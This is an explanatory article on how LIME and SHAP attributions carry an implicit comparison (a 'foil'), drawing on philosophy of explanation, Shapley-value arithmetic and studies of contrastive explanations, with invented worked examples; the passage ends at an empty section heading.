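# The implicit foil in LIME and SHAP explanations of classifier predictions

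## Why-questions, foils and feature attributions

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) explain individual predictions of a machine-learning model, most often a classifier. A classifier takes an input, such as a loan application, a photograph or a film review, and gives each class on a fixed list a numerical class score for how well the input fits it. The prediction is usually the class with the highest score. The explanation refers to parts of the input called features, such as the applicant's income, a patch of the photograph or a word of the review. In their general forms, neither method needs access to the inside of the model. Both run the model on perturbations, which are copies of the input with some features deleted or replaced, and record how the class score changes. The result is a feature attribution, a list of numbers measuring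 how much each feature contributed to the prediction.

People read such a list as the answer to a why-question, such as "Why did the model refuse this loan?" Most philosophers and psychologists who have studied why-questions hold that "Why P?" is short for "Why P rather than Q?", where P happened and Q did not. The philosopher Peter Lipton called P the fact and Q the foil. A feature attribution also involves a comparison, because a score can only be higher or lower than some other score, but users of LIME or SHAP seldom see that other score and rarely choose it.

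### Fact and foil

The standard example is an exchange with the American bank robber Willie Sutton. An interviewer supposedly asked him, "Why did you rob banks?", and he replied that banks were where the money was. The question can be understood in two ways. As Besch and Gerstenberg (2026) explain the joke in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, the interviewer wanted to know why Sutton robbed banks rather than not robbing them, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places.

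Sutton probably never gave the reply. According to the fact-checking site Snopes, he denied it in his autobiography and credited it to a reporter who needed to fill out his copy. A post to a linguists' mailing list, *I rob banks because that's where the money is*, reproduces an early press piece that attributes the line to him. In that account, Sutton had been stealing jewels from society women, found them hard to sell and went back to banks. The reply is a good answer there because the foil was robbing other targets, and money is what banks had that jewel boxes lacked.

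Tim Miller brought this literature to AI researchers in his survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), and he considers perhaps its most important lesson for them to be that explanations are contrastive. His example is "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" The foil might be leaving the door closed, opening the window, or Michael opening the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a bad one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since heat would also be a reason to do that.

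Miller, following Lipton, points out that if the foil is everything other than P, explaining why P rather than not-P requires listing all the causes of P, which is more than people usually want from an explanation. In ordinary conversation, the unstated foil is only part of not-P. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) gives the example "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty", which is an adequate explanation if the alternative was drinking nothing, but not if it was drinking tea.

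The philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber, whose view Miller reports, doubt that every why-question has a foil. They think people sometimes ask about a plain fact out of curiosity, to see how it fits into the world, and that a good answer then traces an unbroken causal chain. They may well be right about people, but the dispute makes little difference for LIME and SHAP. Both methods work from differences between scores and don't trace a causal chain through the model, so their answers have a foil whether or not the user's question had one.

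### The difference condition

Lipton also proposed a test for a good answer, the difference condition. To explain why P rather than Q, one must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of Q's not happening. *Making a Difference* uses the example of paresis, a late effect of untreated syphilis. If Smith had syphilis and Jones did not, Smith's syphilis explains why he rather than Jones contracted paresis. If both men had syphilis, it still caused Smith's paresis but does not explain why he contracted it and Jones did not. The choice of foil therefore affects which causes are explanatory, but not what the causes are.

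The condition is stricter than one proposed by David Lewis, who asked for a cause of the fact that would not have been a cause of the foil, had the foil occurred. Lewis once went to Monash University rather than to Oxford, and the invitation from Monash seems to explain this. Lipton objects that the Monash invitation would pass Lewis's test even if Oxford had also invited him, because it would never have caused a trip to Oxford. But if both universities had invited him, neither invitation would explain his choice. The fact and the foil must differ in the relevant respect. The same requirement applies in the arithmetic of feature attribution, where a feature gets no credit if the explained input and its comparison agree on it.

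Lipton argues that people use a particular foil because "Why did this happen?" is often a question about how things would have been different earlier had it not happened, and such questions are hopelessly vague. If India had had no famine, for example, the rains might have come or the government might have stored food. A specific foil narrows the alternative and also fixes part of the past. Someone who asks why the famine came this year rather than in other years takes the lack of food reserves as given, because India lacked them in those years too, so the answer is the drought. Someone who asks why it struck India rather than other countries with a drought takes the drought as given, so the answer is the lack of reserves. The speaker can hold the similarities between the famine and the foil fixed without knowing all of them.

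Miller applies the condition to an imagined program that classifies arthropods from pictures. An explanation of why it labelled an image a beetle rather than a spider can cite the six legs and leave out the eyes, wings and stinger, which a full account of the label would have to include. The six legs would not explain why it chose "beetle" over "fly", since flies also have six. A user who names a foil also shows which part of the model's behaviour they find puzzling, but people tend to ask only "Why X?", so someone has to draw out the foil or guess it. Miller also distinguishes attribution from explanation: after finding and displaying the causes of an output, one still has to select those that bear on the person's question. By that standard, a feature attribution is only a first step towards an explanation, and it is useful only if its comparison is close to the one the person had in mind.

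### Two contrasts in one answer

According to Besch and Gerstenberg, a complete answer has the form "E happened rather than E′ because of C rather than C′." In Sutton's case, E is robbing banks and E′ is robbing other places, while C is that banks hold money and C′ is that the other places do not. People usually leave C′ unspoken, which is harmless when E′ is clear.

For a classifier, E is the actual prediction, and E′ is the outcome foil, the prediction it is contrasted with, such as another class or a typical score. C is the actual value of a feature, and C′ is the value that replaces it in the comparison. When the replacement values come from one particular input, that input is called the reference input, or baseline. Miller also distinguishes changes to the cause from changes to the outcome. He notes that some writers use "counterfactual" for a case in which the cause is absent, while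 others use it for an outcome that did not occur. He uses "counterfactual" only for the absent cause and calls the outcome that did not occur a "foil".

A second distinction in Miller's survey, which he takes from Van Bouwel and Weber, concerns where the foil lives. One can ask why an object has property P rather than property Q, which is a question about an alternative outcome for the same case. Or one can ask why object *a* has property P while object *b* has property Q. Here both outcomes are real, and they belong to different cases. "Why did the model refuse my application rather than approve it?" is of the one kind, and "Why did it refuse mine and approve my neighbour's?" is of the other. (Their list also has a contrast over time, as when a model approved an applicant last year and refuses her now.)

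A reference input of either kind is possible. It may be the applicant's own form with a higher income typed in, or the neighbour's form as he submitted it. The two can give different attributions even if the model approves both, because the neighbour differs from the applicant in many things besides income. Lipton thought the two kinds of question are connected, because a real second case is often a surrogate. In his view, people ask about Jones because they want to know what would have been different about Smith had Smith stayed healthy, and Jones gives them a definite case to compare with Smith. This suggests a reason to use real reference inputs, but also a way they can fail, since the neighbour is a good stand-in only if he resembles the applicant in the respects the applicant takes for granted.

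The reference input can still vary after the outcome foil is fixed. This is easiest to see with two classes, where there is only one alternative prediction. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) distinguishes contrastive explanations, which set out the differences between two outcomes, from counterfactual ones, which identify small changes to the input that would lead to another outcome, and observes that the distinction is less clear in binary tasks. If an application is refused, the only alternative is approval, but many different applications would have been approved, and each could serve as the reference input.

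### The Shapley value

Suppose that an input and its reference differ in several features at once. How much of the difference in score belongs to each? SHAP's answer comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley introduced a rule in 1951 for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it. Here the players are the features. A coalition S is a set of features that keep their actual values while the others count as absent, and the value function v assigns a model output v(S) to each coalition. If N is the set of all n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

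```
φ(i) = sum over all S ⊆ N \ {i} of

       |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)!
       ─────────────────────  ·  [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]
                n!
```

The square bracket is the change in output when feature i joins the coalition S, and the fraction is the weight on that change. If all features start absent and are added one at a time, the Shapley value is the average change in output when i is added, taken over all possible orders.

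Four axioms single out this rule, and no other rule satisfies them all:

- Efficiency: the values of all the features add up to v(N) − v(∅), the gap between the output for the actual input and the output with every feature absent.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same difference to every coalition containing neither of them receive the same value.
- Null player: a feature that never changes the output receives zero.
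- Additivity: if one value function is the sum of two others, each feature's value under it is the sum of its values under those two.

The axioms determine how to divide the gap but not which gap to divide, because they hold for any value function, and the value function defines what "absent" means. By efficiency, the attributions sum to the actual score minus v(∅), so v(∅) is the outcome foil in numerical form. With a single reference input, an absent feature takes its reference value, and v(S) is the classifier's score for an input that combines actual and reference values. SHAP typically averages over a background set of reference inputs. LIME instead fits a simple model to the scores of many perturbed inputs.

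### A worked example

In an invented example, a sentiment classifier scores two-word reviews from 0 to 1 for the class "positive" and predicts "negative" below 0.5. It scores "not good" at 0.10, "very good" at 0.95 and "not bad" at 0.70. The question is why the classifier labels "not good" negative rather than positive.

If the reference input is "very good", then v(∅), the score with both words of "not good" absent, is 0.95. Replacing "very" with "not" lowers the score by 0.85. Adding "good" changes nothing because the reference already contains it. These effects are the same in either order, so "not" receives −0.85 and "good" receives zero. If the reference is "not bad" instead, "not" is the shared word, and replacing "bad" with "good" lowers the score from 0.70 to 0.10. The whole −0.60 therefore goes to "good".

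| Reference input | Its score | Value of "not" | Value of "good" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "very good" | 0.95 | −0.85 | 0 | −0.85 |
| "not bad" | 0.70 | 0 | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| "very bad" | 0.05 | −0.10 | +0.15 | +0.05 |

The first two rows have the same classifier, input and class in question, and the classifier predicts "positive" for both references, but one row attributes the result entirely to "not" and the other entirely to "good". Neither attribution is wrong, because each satisfies the difference condition for its own comparison, just as the drought and the empty granaries each explained the famine against a different foil. A user who sees the two numbers without the reference cannot tell which comparison produced them.

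In the third row, where "very bad" has an invented score of 0.05, both words differ, so each word's attribution is an average over the two orders of substitution. If "not" is substituted first, "very bad" becomes "not bad" and the score rises by 0.65; if it is substituted after "good", "very good" becomes "not good" and the score drops by 0.85. The average is −0.10. For "good" the two changes are +0.90 and −0.60, which average to +0.15, so the word that received the entire negative attribution in the previous row now has a positive value. The classifier also predicts "negative" for "very bad", so there is no longer a contrast between classes, and the attribution divides a difference of 0.05 that few people would think to ask about.

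Lipton listed the case of several differences, some with opposing effects, among the questions his account left open. The Shapley value handles this case by averaging over intermediate inputs, but here the average hides how strongly each word's effect depends on the other word.

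## The alternative outcome: all other classes, or one in particular

When a classifier has three or more classes, the outcome foil can be one particular class or all the other classes together. Users of LIME or SHAP decide which by choosing which of the classifier's output numbers to explain, usually without thinking of it as a choice of foil.

### Probabilities, logits and differences

Most neural classifiers compute a raw score for each class, called a logit, and convert the logits into probabilities with the softmax function. If z(k) is the logit of class k and there are K classes, the probability of k is

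```
                     exp z(k)
p(k) = ─────────────────────────────────────
        exp z(1) + exp z(2) + ... + exp z(K)
```

Probabilities add up to 1, so the probability of class P can rise only if the combined probability of the other classes falls. An attribution of p(P) is therefore an answer to "Why P rather than anything else?" But the classes with high logits make up most of the softmax denominator, so in practice the foil is mainly P's closest competitors, and the attribution does not show which classes those are.

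The logit of P does not compare P with any other class. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a feature that does only this gets credit for P, and equal credit for every other class, without affecting the prediction. Hentschel (2026), in the self-published working paper *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*, removes this shared credit by subtracting the average of all K logits from each one. The foil is then the average of all the classes, and each feature's attributions sum to zero across them.

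To explain why P rather than Q, one explains the difference between their logits. If p(P) is divided by p(Q), the shared denominator cancels:

```
log [ p(P) / p(Q) ]  =  log [ exp z(P) / exp z(Q) ]  =  z(P) − z(Q)
```

No other class appears on the right-hand side, so a third class could take nearly all the probability without changing the ratio of p(P) to p(Q).

A user who has the attributions for each logit can subtract them to get the attributions for this difference, because the additivity axiom makes a feature's Shapley value for z(P) − z(Q) equal to its value for z(P) minus its value for z(Q). The subtraction works only if both sets of attributions use the same background distribution. It can also fail in KernelSHAP, SHAP's general-purpose estimator, which by default fits a sparse model to each class separately and may keep different features for each. Hentschel found that this breaks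 the identities linking the classes, and that switching off the sparsity penalty restores them. Subtracting the attributions of two probabilities is also valid, but the result explains p(P) − p(Q), which does depend on the other classes.

Even when Q is named as the alternative, the explanation still depends on a comparison with the reference input. By the efficiency property of Shapley values, the attributions for P minus those for Q sum to P's lead over Q on the explained input minus its lead on the reference input, or minus its average lead over a background dataset. If P already leads on the reference, the attributions explain only the additional lead.

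### A wolf, a husky and a sheep

In an invented example, a classifier labels a photograph "wolf". The photograph contains snow and an animal with a certain ear shape. When both features are absent, the logits of "wolf" and "husky" are zero. Snow adds 1.0 to "wolf" and 0.8 to "husky", while ear shape adds 0.6 to "wolf" and −0.4 to "husky". The effects on the logits do not interact, so each is also the feature's Shapley value for that logit. A third class, "sheep", has a logit of 1.5 regardless of either feature.

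| Output explained | Snow | Ear shape | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of "wolf" | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Logit of "husky" | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| Logit of "wolf" minus logit of "husky" | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Centred logit of "wolf", three classes | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| Probability of "wolf", without "sheep" | 0.044 | 0.225 | 0.269 |
| Probability of "wolf", with "sheep" | 0.163 | 0.136 | 0.299 |

Snow contributes the most to the logit of "wolf", but it contributes nearly as much to the logit of "husky", so it explains little of why the classifier chose one over the other. Ear shape explains most of that choice. It adds 1.0 to the difference between the two logits, 0.4 of which comes from lowering the logit of "husky". An attribution for "wolf" alone cannot show this 0.4, because lowering the logit of "husky" does not change the logit of "wolf".

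The last two rows show how much the probability depends on which other classes exist. If the only other class is "husky", ear shape has by far the largest attribution. When "sheep" is added, snow has the largest, because it raises "wolf" relative to "sheep" by more than ear shape does. Adding "sheep" doesn't change either feature's effect on "wolf" or "husky". The probability of "wolf" falls from 0.77 to 0.45 but is still 3.3 times that of "husky", and the third row of the table stays the same. A user who wanted to know why the classifier chose "wolf" over "husky" would wrongly conclude from the attribution of the probability that snow was the main reason.

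### Foil trees

Subtraction requires a score for each class. van der Waa, Robeer and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees*, proposed a method that needs only the predicted labels and returns rules instead of numbers. They considered comparing the ranked feature lists for the two classes and rejected it, because a feature can hold the same rank in both lists and still work in quite different ways for each class. Their alternative is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on the features that ends in "leaves", each labelled with a class. The steps are:

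1. Take the classifier's prediction as the fact.
2. Take the foil from the user's question or, if the user named none, choose one, such as the second most likely class.
3. Sample or generate other inputs and label them with the classifier's own predictions.
4. Train a decision tree to separate the foil class from all other classes, giving more weight to inputs that resemble the one in question, as LIME does.
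5. Find the leaf that the input in question falls into.
6. Find the nearest leaf labelled with the foil, counting the tests between the two leaves.
7. Discard the tests that both leaves share, and merge the remaining tests that concern the same feature.
8. Present what is left as the explanation.

For the photograph, the tree might test for snow first and then for ear shape. If the photograph's leaf and the nearest "husky" leaf are both on the snowy side, step 7 removes snow, and the explanation is that the ears would have to be more pointed for the animal to be a husky. This applies Lipton's difference condition to the branches of a tree.

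The tree separates "husky" from every other class, so the photograph's leaf means "not husky" and may hold sheep as well as wolves. The answer is therefore closer to "why not husky?" than to "why wolf rather than husky?" As van der Waa and colleagues point out, the method is also asymmetric, because asking why husky and not wolf requires a different tree, one trained to recognise wolves. With logit differences, swapping fact and foil only reverses the signs.

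They evaluated the method with four kinds of classifier on three small data sets, about iris flowers, diabetes and heart disease. The explanations contained 1.33 tests on average, although the data sets have between 4 and 13 features, and the trees matched the classifiers' predictions with a mean F1 score of 0.93 out of 1. For three of the four diabetes classifiers, the method sometimes found no difference between fact and foil. The foil was always the second most likely class, which they admit may not be the contrast the user wants. The diabetes data has only two classes, so no other foil was possible there. The results support the method's brevity and its fidelity to the classifier, but they did not test the explanations on users, so the results provide little evidence about whether the method helps someone who has a particular rival class in mind.

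The nearest leaf is also a questionable choice because it may cover only a few inputs or misclassify many of them. A more accurate leaf could give a slightly longer explanation that holds more generally. Van der Waa and colleagues suggested weighting the search by accuracy but left this to later work.

### Contrasts between classes in language models

Researchers on language models have built the foil into the computation itself. Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, start from the last layer of a neural text classifier. By that point the network has turned the text into a list of numbers, a vector **h**, and the logit of each class is the product of **h** with that class's weight vector **w**. The difference between two logits is therefore

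```
z(P) − z(Q)  =  ( w(P) − w(Q) ) · h
```

and only the part of **h** that lies along the direction **w**(P) − **w**(Q) affects it. Anything at right angles to that direction supports P and Q equally. They project **h** onto it and discard the rest.

To measure what a feature contributes, they remove it and record the change in p(P) / (p(P) + p(Q)), the probability of P when only P and Q are allowed. This fraction depends only on the logit difference z(P) − z(Q), so the other classes don't affect it either. The projection preserves this difference and therefore doesn't change the measure.

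In one test, Jacovi and colleagues used natural language inference, where a model decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. Models tend to predict "entailment" when the premise contains all the content words of the hypothesis. Removing the information about this overlap from the model's internal vector changed the measure by 0.433 with "neutral" as the foil, but by only 0.006 with "contradiction". Overlap is thus a reason for predicting entailment rather than neutrality, but is almost irrelevant to the choice between entailment and contradiction. An attribution for "entailment" alone would not show this difference.

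Their other test used short biographies that a model sorts into 27 professions. They masked names and pronouns, which often reveal gender. For texts the model had labelled "paralegal", the measure fell by 10.5 percentage points on average with "attorney" as the foil, but by 1.2 with "accountant" and 0.02 with "composer". In the data, 9% of paralegals and 62% of attorneys are men. Someone auditing the model for gender bias could easily miss this effect by choosing an unsuitable foil or averaging over all foils.

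Jacovi and colleagues also looked at individual errors by the inference model, comparing an ordinary explanation with one for each foil. In the examples they print, the ordinary explanation usually highlights the same phrase as the explanation for one of the foils, most often the correct label. They suggest that the ordinary explanation may be implicitly contrastive. A handful of examples cannot establish this, but it is consistent with the arithmetic of probabilities, where the closest competitor dominates the comparison.

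The problem is larger for a model that predicts the next word, because each of the tens of thousands of words in its vocabulary is a class. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) uses the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Ordinary methods usually give the most credit to "from", the last word of the prompt. That word explains why the next one ends in "-ing", but it would explain "crying" or "walking" equally well. If the foil is "crying", the credit goes to "dog", and if it is "walking", the credit goes to "stop".

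They adapted three existing methods by replacing the output for the predicted word with that output minus the foil's. The simplest, erasure, blanks out one input word at a time and records the change. If q(P) and q(Q) are the outputs for the two words and a prime marks the outputs after erasure, the contrastive score is

```
[ q(P) − q′(P) ]  −  [ q(Q) − q′(Q) ]
```

This is again the score for P minus the score for Q. The second method, gradient × input, multiplies the output's sensitivity to a word by that word's numerical representation, and allows the same subtraction. The third, gradient norm, does not, because it takes the overall size of the sensitivity and ignores its direction. Subtracting the sizes of two sensitivities generally doesn't give the size of their difference, so the gradient norm has to be computed again for each foil.

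Yin and Neubig tested the explanations on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, where only one sentence is grammatical. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", the word "teenagers" rules out "herself", so a good explanation of the choice should highlight "teenagers". Across 12 types of grammatical contrast and two models, the contrastive versions matched the decisive word better overall than the ordinary versions, which did not always beat random scores. For most methods, the advantage grew with the distance between the decisive word and the predicted word, as expected if the ordinary versions put too much weight on the nearest word.

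They also asked 10 graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. Without an explanation, the students were right 61.4% of the time. Gradient × input raised this to 64.0% in its ordinary form and 65.6% in its contrastive form, while erasure raised it to 63.1% and 64.6%. The differences between the two forms were statistically significant but only about one and a half points. On sentences where GPT-2 had picked the wrong word, the students stayed close to chance with or without an explanation. Their opinions of erasure differed much more between the two forms, as they called its explanations useful in 46.5% of cases in the ordinary form and 64.9% in the contrastive form. The task favoured contrastive explanations because it always offered two words and the contrastive explanation was about those two.

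With a vocabulary this large, it matters how precisely a user must name the foil. Yin and Neubig computed explanations for frequent words against 10,000 foils each and grouped the foils whose explanations were similar. When the predicted word was "he", one group consisted of "she", "her", "hers" and "herself". When it was a singular noun, one group consisted of plural nouns, and when it was "man", one group consisted of words for inanimate things, such as "fruit" and "ship". So a roughly chosen foil may be good enough if it differs from the prediction in the way the user cares about.

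### Whether the prediction is kept

In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) change the value function, v(S), and keep the rest of the Shapley formula. Ordinarily, v(S) is the model's average output over inputs that match the explained input on the features in S. They argue that these averages can make even exactly computed SHAP scores misleading.

Their example is a small model with two features, each 0 or 1. It outputs 1 whenever feature 1 is 1, whatever feature 2 is. If feature 1 is 0, it outputs −0.5 when feature 2 is 0 and 1.5 when feature 2 is 1. The input to explain is (1, 1), with output 1. Only a change in feature 1 can alter this output, and as long as feature 1 stays put, feature 2 is idle. With all four inputs equally likely, the coalition values are:

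| Coalition | Average output | Share of inputs that keep the output | Output guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Feature 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Feature 2 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the average output, feature 1 adds 0.25 if it comes first and −0.25 if it comes second, so its score is 0. Feature 2 adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its score is 0.25. All the credit goes to feature 2, which is irrelevant here because feature 1's value is enough to determine the output. This happens because of the outputs −0.5 and 1.5, which arise only when feature 1 has changed. Adjusting those two outputs can give the features almost any scores.

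The last two columns correspond to two of the new value functions, with any output other than 1 counted as a change here. For a classifier, one function gives the share of inputs matching the explained input on the features in S that keep its predicted class. The stricter function gives 1 if all of those inputs keep the class and 0 otherwise. In the example, feature 1 scores 0.5 under the share function and 1 under the stricter one, and feature 2 scores 0 under both.

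Neither function depends on the numbers assigned to the classes, which matters if someone has coded the classes as 1, 2 and 3 and averaged the codes. Only the strict version ensures that a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant, meaning that it belongs to no minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction. Létoffé and colleagues concede that the share can still fail to meet this condition, because it amounts to ordinary SHAP applied to a yes-or-no classifier, and earlier work had found misleading scores for such classifiers too. In a test on six small decision trees from that work, SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of 112 inputs, while an approximation based on the share never did.

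Practitioners usually explain a probability or a logit and don't average class codes, which weakens the examples with coded classes. But the failures also occur with yes-or-no outputs. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) answers a similar criticism with a model whose output varies continuously, and the scores are misleading there too.

The strict version's scores are never negative, so they cannot show that a feature counted against the prediction. A set of features that keeps the class for 99% of inputs gets the same low value as one that keeps it for 10%. Computing the scores exactly is also NP-hard (no known method is fast in every case), even for some logical circuits on which ordinary SHAP scores are easy to compute.

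Marques-Silva and colleagues therefore estimate them with a program called nuSHAP, which checks the guarantee only against a sample of inputs. It adds features in random orders and counts how often each one turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one. They compared its five top-ranked features with SHAP's on 11 data sets, scoring the overlap from 0 to 1. The overlap averaged 0.84 for iris flowers, 0.37 for a census data set and 0.0 for images of handwritten digits. They conclude that SHAP's rankings were misleading in almost all the tests. But low overlap shows only that the programs disagree, and it counts against SHAP only if nuSHAP's standard is right. For the digits, the sample had about 2,900 images of 784 pixels each, so a set of pixels could pass the check simply because no sampled image contradicted it.

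The new value functions also leave the foil as all other classes, since they record only whether the predicted class changes, not which class replaces it. In the wolf example, suppose each feature can only be as it is in the photograph or absent. The classifier predicts "sheep" unless snow and ear shape are both present, so neither feature alone guarantees "wolf", and each gets a strict score of 0.5. The scores no longer show the larger effect of ear shape on the choice between wolf and husky. They are equal because of "sheep", a class that the user may never have considered and that the explanation does not mention.

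## What LIME compares an input with

LIME fits one linear formula to the classifier's scores for many perturbations of the input and uses the coefficients as attributions. The foil is therefore a mixture of altered inputs rather than a single reference input. The makeup of this mixture depends on settings that most users leave at their defaults.

### The algorithm

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* Some details of the software have changed since then, but the steps are the same:

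1. Describe the input by a list of simplified features, each of which can be on or off. In the original input they are all on.
2. Create perturbations by switching off random sets of features.
3. Turn each perturbation back into a text, an image or a table row, and record the classifier's score for one class.
4. Give each perturbation a weight that falls with its distance from the original input.
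5. Fit a linear model that predicts the scores from the on/off features, with more influence for the perturbations that have more weight.
6. Show the user the largest coefficients.

In symbols, let f(z) be the classifier's score for perturbation z, and let z′(j) be 1 if feature j is on and 0 if it is off. LIME chooses an intercept b and coefficients w(1), ..., w(d) to minimise

```
sum over z of  π(z) · [ f(z) − b − w(1)·z′(1) − ... − w(d)·z′(d) ]²

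where  π(z) = exp( −D(z)² / 2σ² )
```

Here D(z) is the distance between z and the original input, and σ is the kernel width. With a small σ, the weight falls quickly as the distance grows. (Ribeiro and colleagues wrote σ² instead of 2σ², which only rescales the width.)

The simplified features need not be the ones the classifier uses, which limits what an explanation can refer to. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro". Switching patches of the photograph on and off cannot explain the label, because every patch is sepia.

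LIME explains each class separately, so when f is a probability, the outcome foil is all the other classes together. According to its documentation, the LIME package explains class 1 (the second class, since numbering starts at 0) by default for text and tables. This is harmless with two classes, because explaining the other class only reverses the signs, but with more classes, a user who keeps the default may get an explanation of a class the classifier did not predict.

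### What it means to switch a feature off

In a text, each feature is a word, and LIME removes it by deleting every occurrence. If the user specifies that word positions matter, LIME instead replaces the word with the dummy word "UNKWORDZ".

In an image, each feature is a superpixel, a patch of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. Ribeiro and colleagues greyed out the patches they switched off. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) explains that the package now fills each switched-off patch with its average colour unless the user picks a fixed colour. The documentation has only a "TODO" placeholder for this setting.

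A value usually can't be deleted from a table row, because most classifiers need one in every column. LIME instead splits each numerical column into four bins at the quartiles of the training data. A feature is on if the perturbed value falls into the same bin as the actual value, and off if it falls into any other bin. For a categorical column, "off" means any other category.

| | Text | Images | Tables |
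|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | A word | A patch | A bin or category |
| "Off" | Word deleted | Patch filled with its average colour | Value from another bin or category |
| Perturbations | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Distance | Cosine | Cosine | Euclidean |
| Kernel width | 25 | 0.25 | 0.75 × √(number of columns) |

When every feature is off, a text is an empty string and an image is a set of patches, each a uniform color. In a table, many different rows have every feature off, so there is no single blank input to compare with.

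These defaults are specific to one package. The wrapper in KDD Lab's *Source code for xailib.explainers.lime_explainer* turns the bins off unless the user asks for them. Without bins, LIME draws numerical values from a normal distribution centred on the column's training mean. So two people who report "LIME scores" for the same prediction may have made different comparisons.

### Deleting words from "not good"

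Take the review "not good" again, with invented scores for its fragments. The classifier's score for "positive" is 0.1 for the whole text, 0.9 for "good", 0.4 for "not" and 0.5 for an empty text. If all four texts count equally, the coefficient of a word is the average score with the word minus the average score without it:

```
"not":   (0.1 + 0.4)/2 − (0.9 + 0.5)/2  =  −0.45
"good":  (0.1 + 0.9)/2 − (0.4 + 0.5)/2  =  +0.05
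```

The foil for "not" is a text without "not", which contains "good" half the time. LIME never replaces one word with another, so it cannot explain why the input is negative when "very good" or "not bad" is positive. It also relies on the scores of "not" alone and of an empty text, and a classifier trained on real reviews may not score these sensibly.

The kernel width changes the mixture. In the next table, the full text always has weight 1, and the one-word texts and the empty text have less weight because they are further from it.

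| Weight of each one-word text | Weight of the empty text | "not" | "good" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.45 | +0.05 | −0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.66 | −0.16 | −0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.80 | −0.30 | −1.10 |

In the last row, each coefficient is the effect of deleting that word from the full text. Deleting "good" from "not good" raises the score from 0.1 to 0.4, so "good" gets a negative coefficient. In the first row, the coefficient also reflects the effect of adding "good" to an empty text, which raises the score from 0.5 to 0.9, and it comes out slightly positive. The classifier is the same in both rows, but whether "good" supports or opposes the label depends on how much weight the empty text has.

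### Comparing a value with the other bins

Suppose a loan classifier's score for "approve" depends only on income, and its average score in the four income bins is 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. LIME samples the bins with equal probability, so its coefficient for income is the average score in the applicant's own bin minus the average over the other three.

| Applicant's bin | Average score | Average in the other three bins | LIME's coefficient |
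|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.1 | 0.57 | −0.47 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| Third | 0.5 | 0.43 | +0.07 |
| Highest | 0.9 | 0.30 | +0.60 |

For an applicant in the third bin, the foil is "any other bin". The coefficient of +0.07 is the average of a gain of 0.4 over the lowest bin, a gain of 0.2 over the second and a loss of 0.4 against the highest. An applicant who has been refused is probably wondering about a higher income, for which the relevant number is −0.4, but LIME's coefficient indicates that her income counted slightly in her favour.

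Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) proved in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* that this is how the method works in general. They showed that as the number of perturbations grows, the coefficients settle on values that one can write down exactly. If the kernel is very wide, the coefficient of feature j, with p bins per feature, is

```
w(j)  =  p/(p − 1) · ( average score when feature j is in its own bin
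                        −  average score over all perturbations )
```

which is the same as the own-bin average minus the average over the other bins. For linear models, they found that the kernel width has no effect on the coefficients at all. The same algebra holds for any additive model, meaning one whose score is a sum of separate contributions from each feature. The width matters only when features interact, because it affects which values the other features have while LIME compares the bins of this one.

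Their result assumes a bounded score, numerical features, no feature selection and a case within the range of the training data. It also leaves out the package's ridge penalty on large coefficients, but the default penalty is negligible with thousands of perturbations.

Several properties follow from the formula. Features that the model ignores get a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise. The coefficients for the sum of two models are the sums of the two models' coefficients, so subtracting one class's coefficients from another's works as it does for Shapley values, provided that LIME keeps all the features for both classes. Two applicants whose values fall into the same bins get the same explanation, even if the model gives them different scores. Applicants who are nearly identical but fall on either side of a bin boundary can get quite different explanations.

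Users may not expect this kind of comparison. In *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023) interpret a LIME weight as the change in the outcome when a feature changes by one unit and the others stay the same. Linear coefficients are normally read this way, and the reading is nearly right for LIME when binning is turned off. With the default settings, a coefficient of +0.07 for income compares being in the input's income bin with being above or below it, and does not measure the effect of one more unit of income.

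Garreau and Mardaoui derived a similar formula for images. LIME switches each patch off with probability ½, and with a very wide kernel, a patch's coefficient is the average score with the patch on minus the average score with it off. The wide-kernel formulas are only approximate at ordinary widths. For linear models of text, *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) found that widening the kernel beyond the usual setting hardly changes the explanations, but the approximation becomes doubtful when the kernel is narrow.

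### When a feature the model uses gets a score of zero

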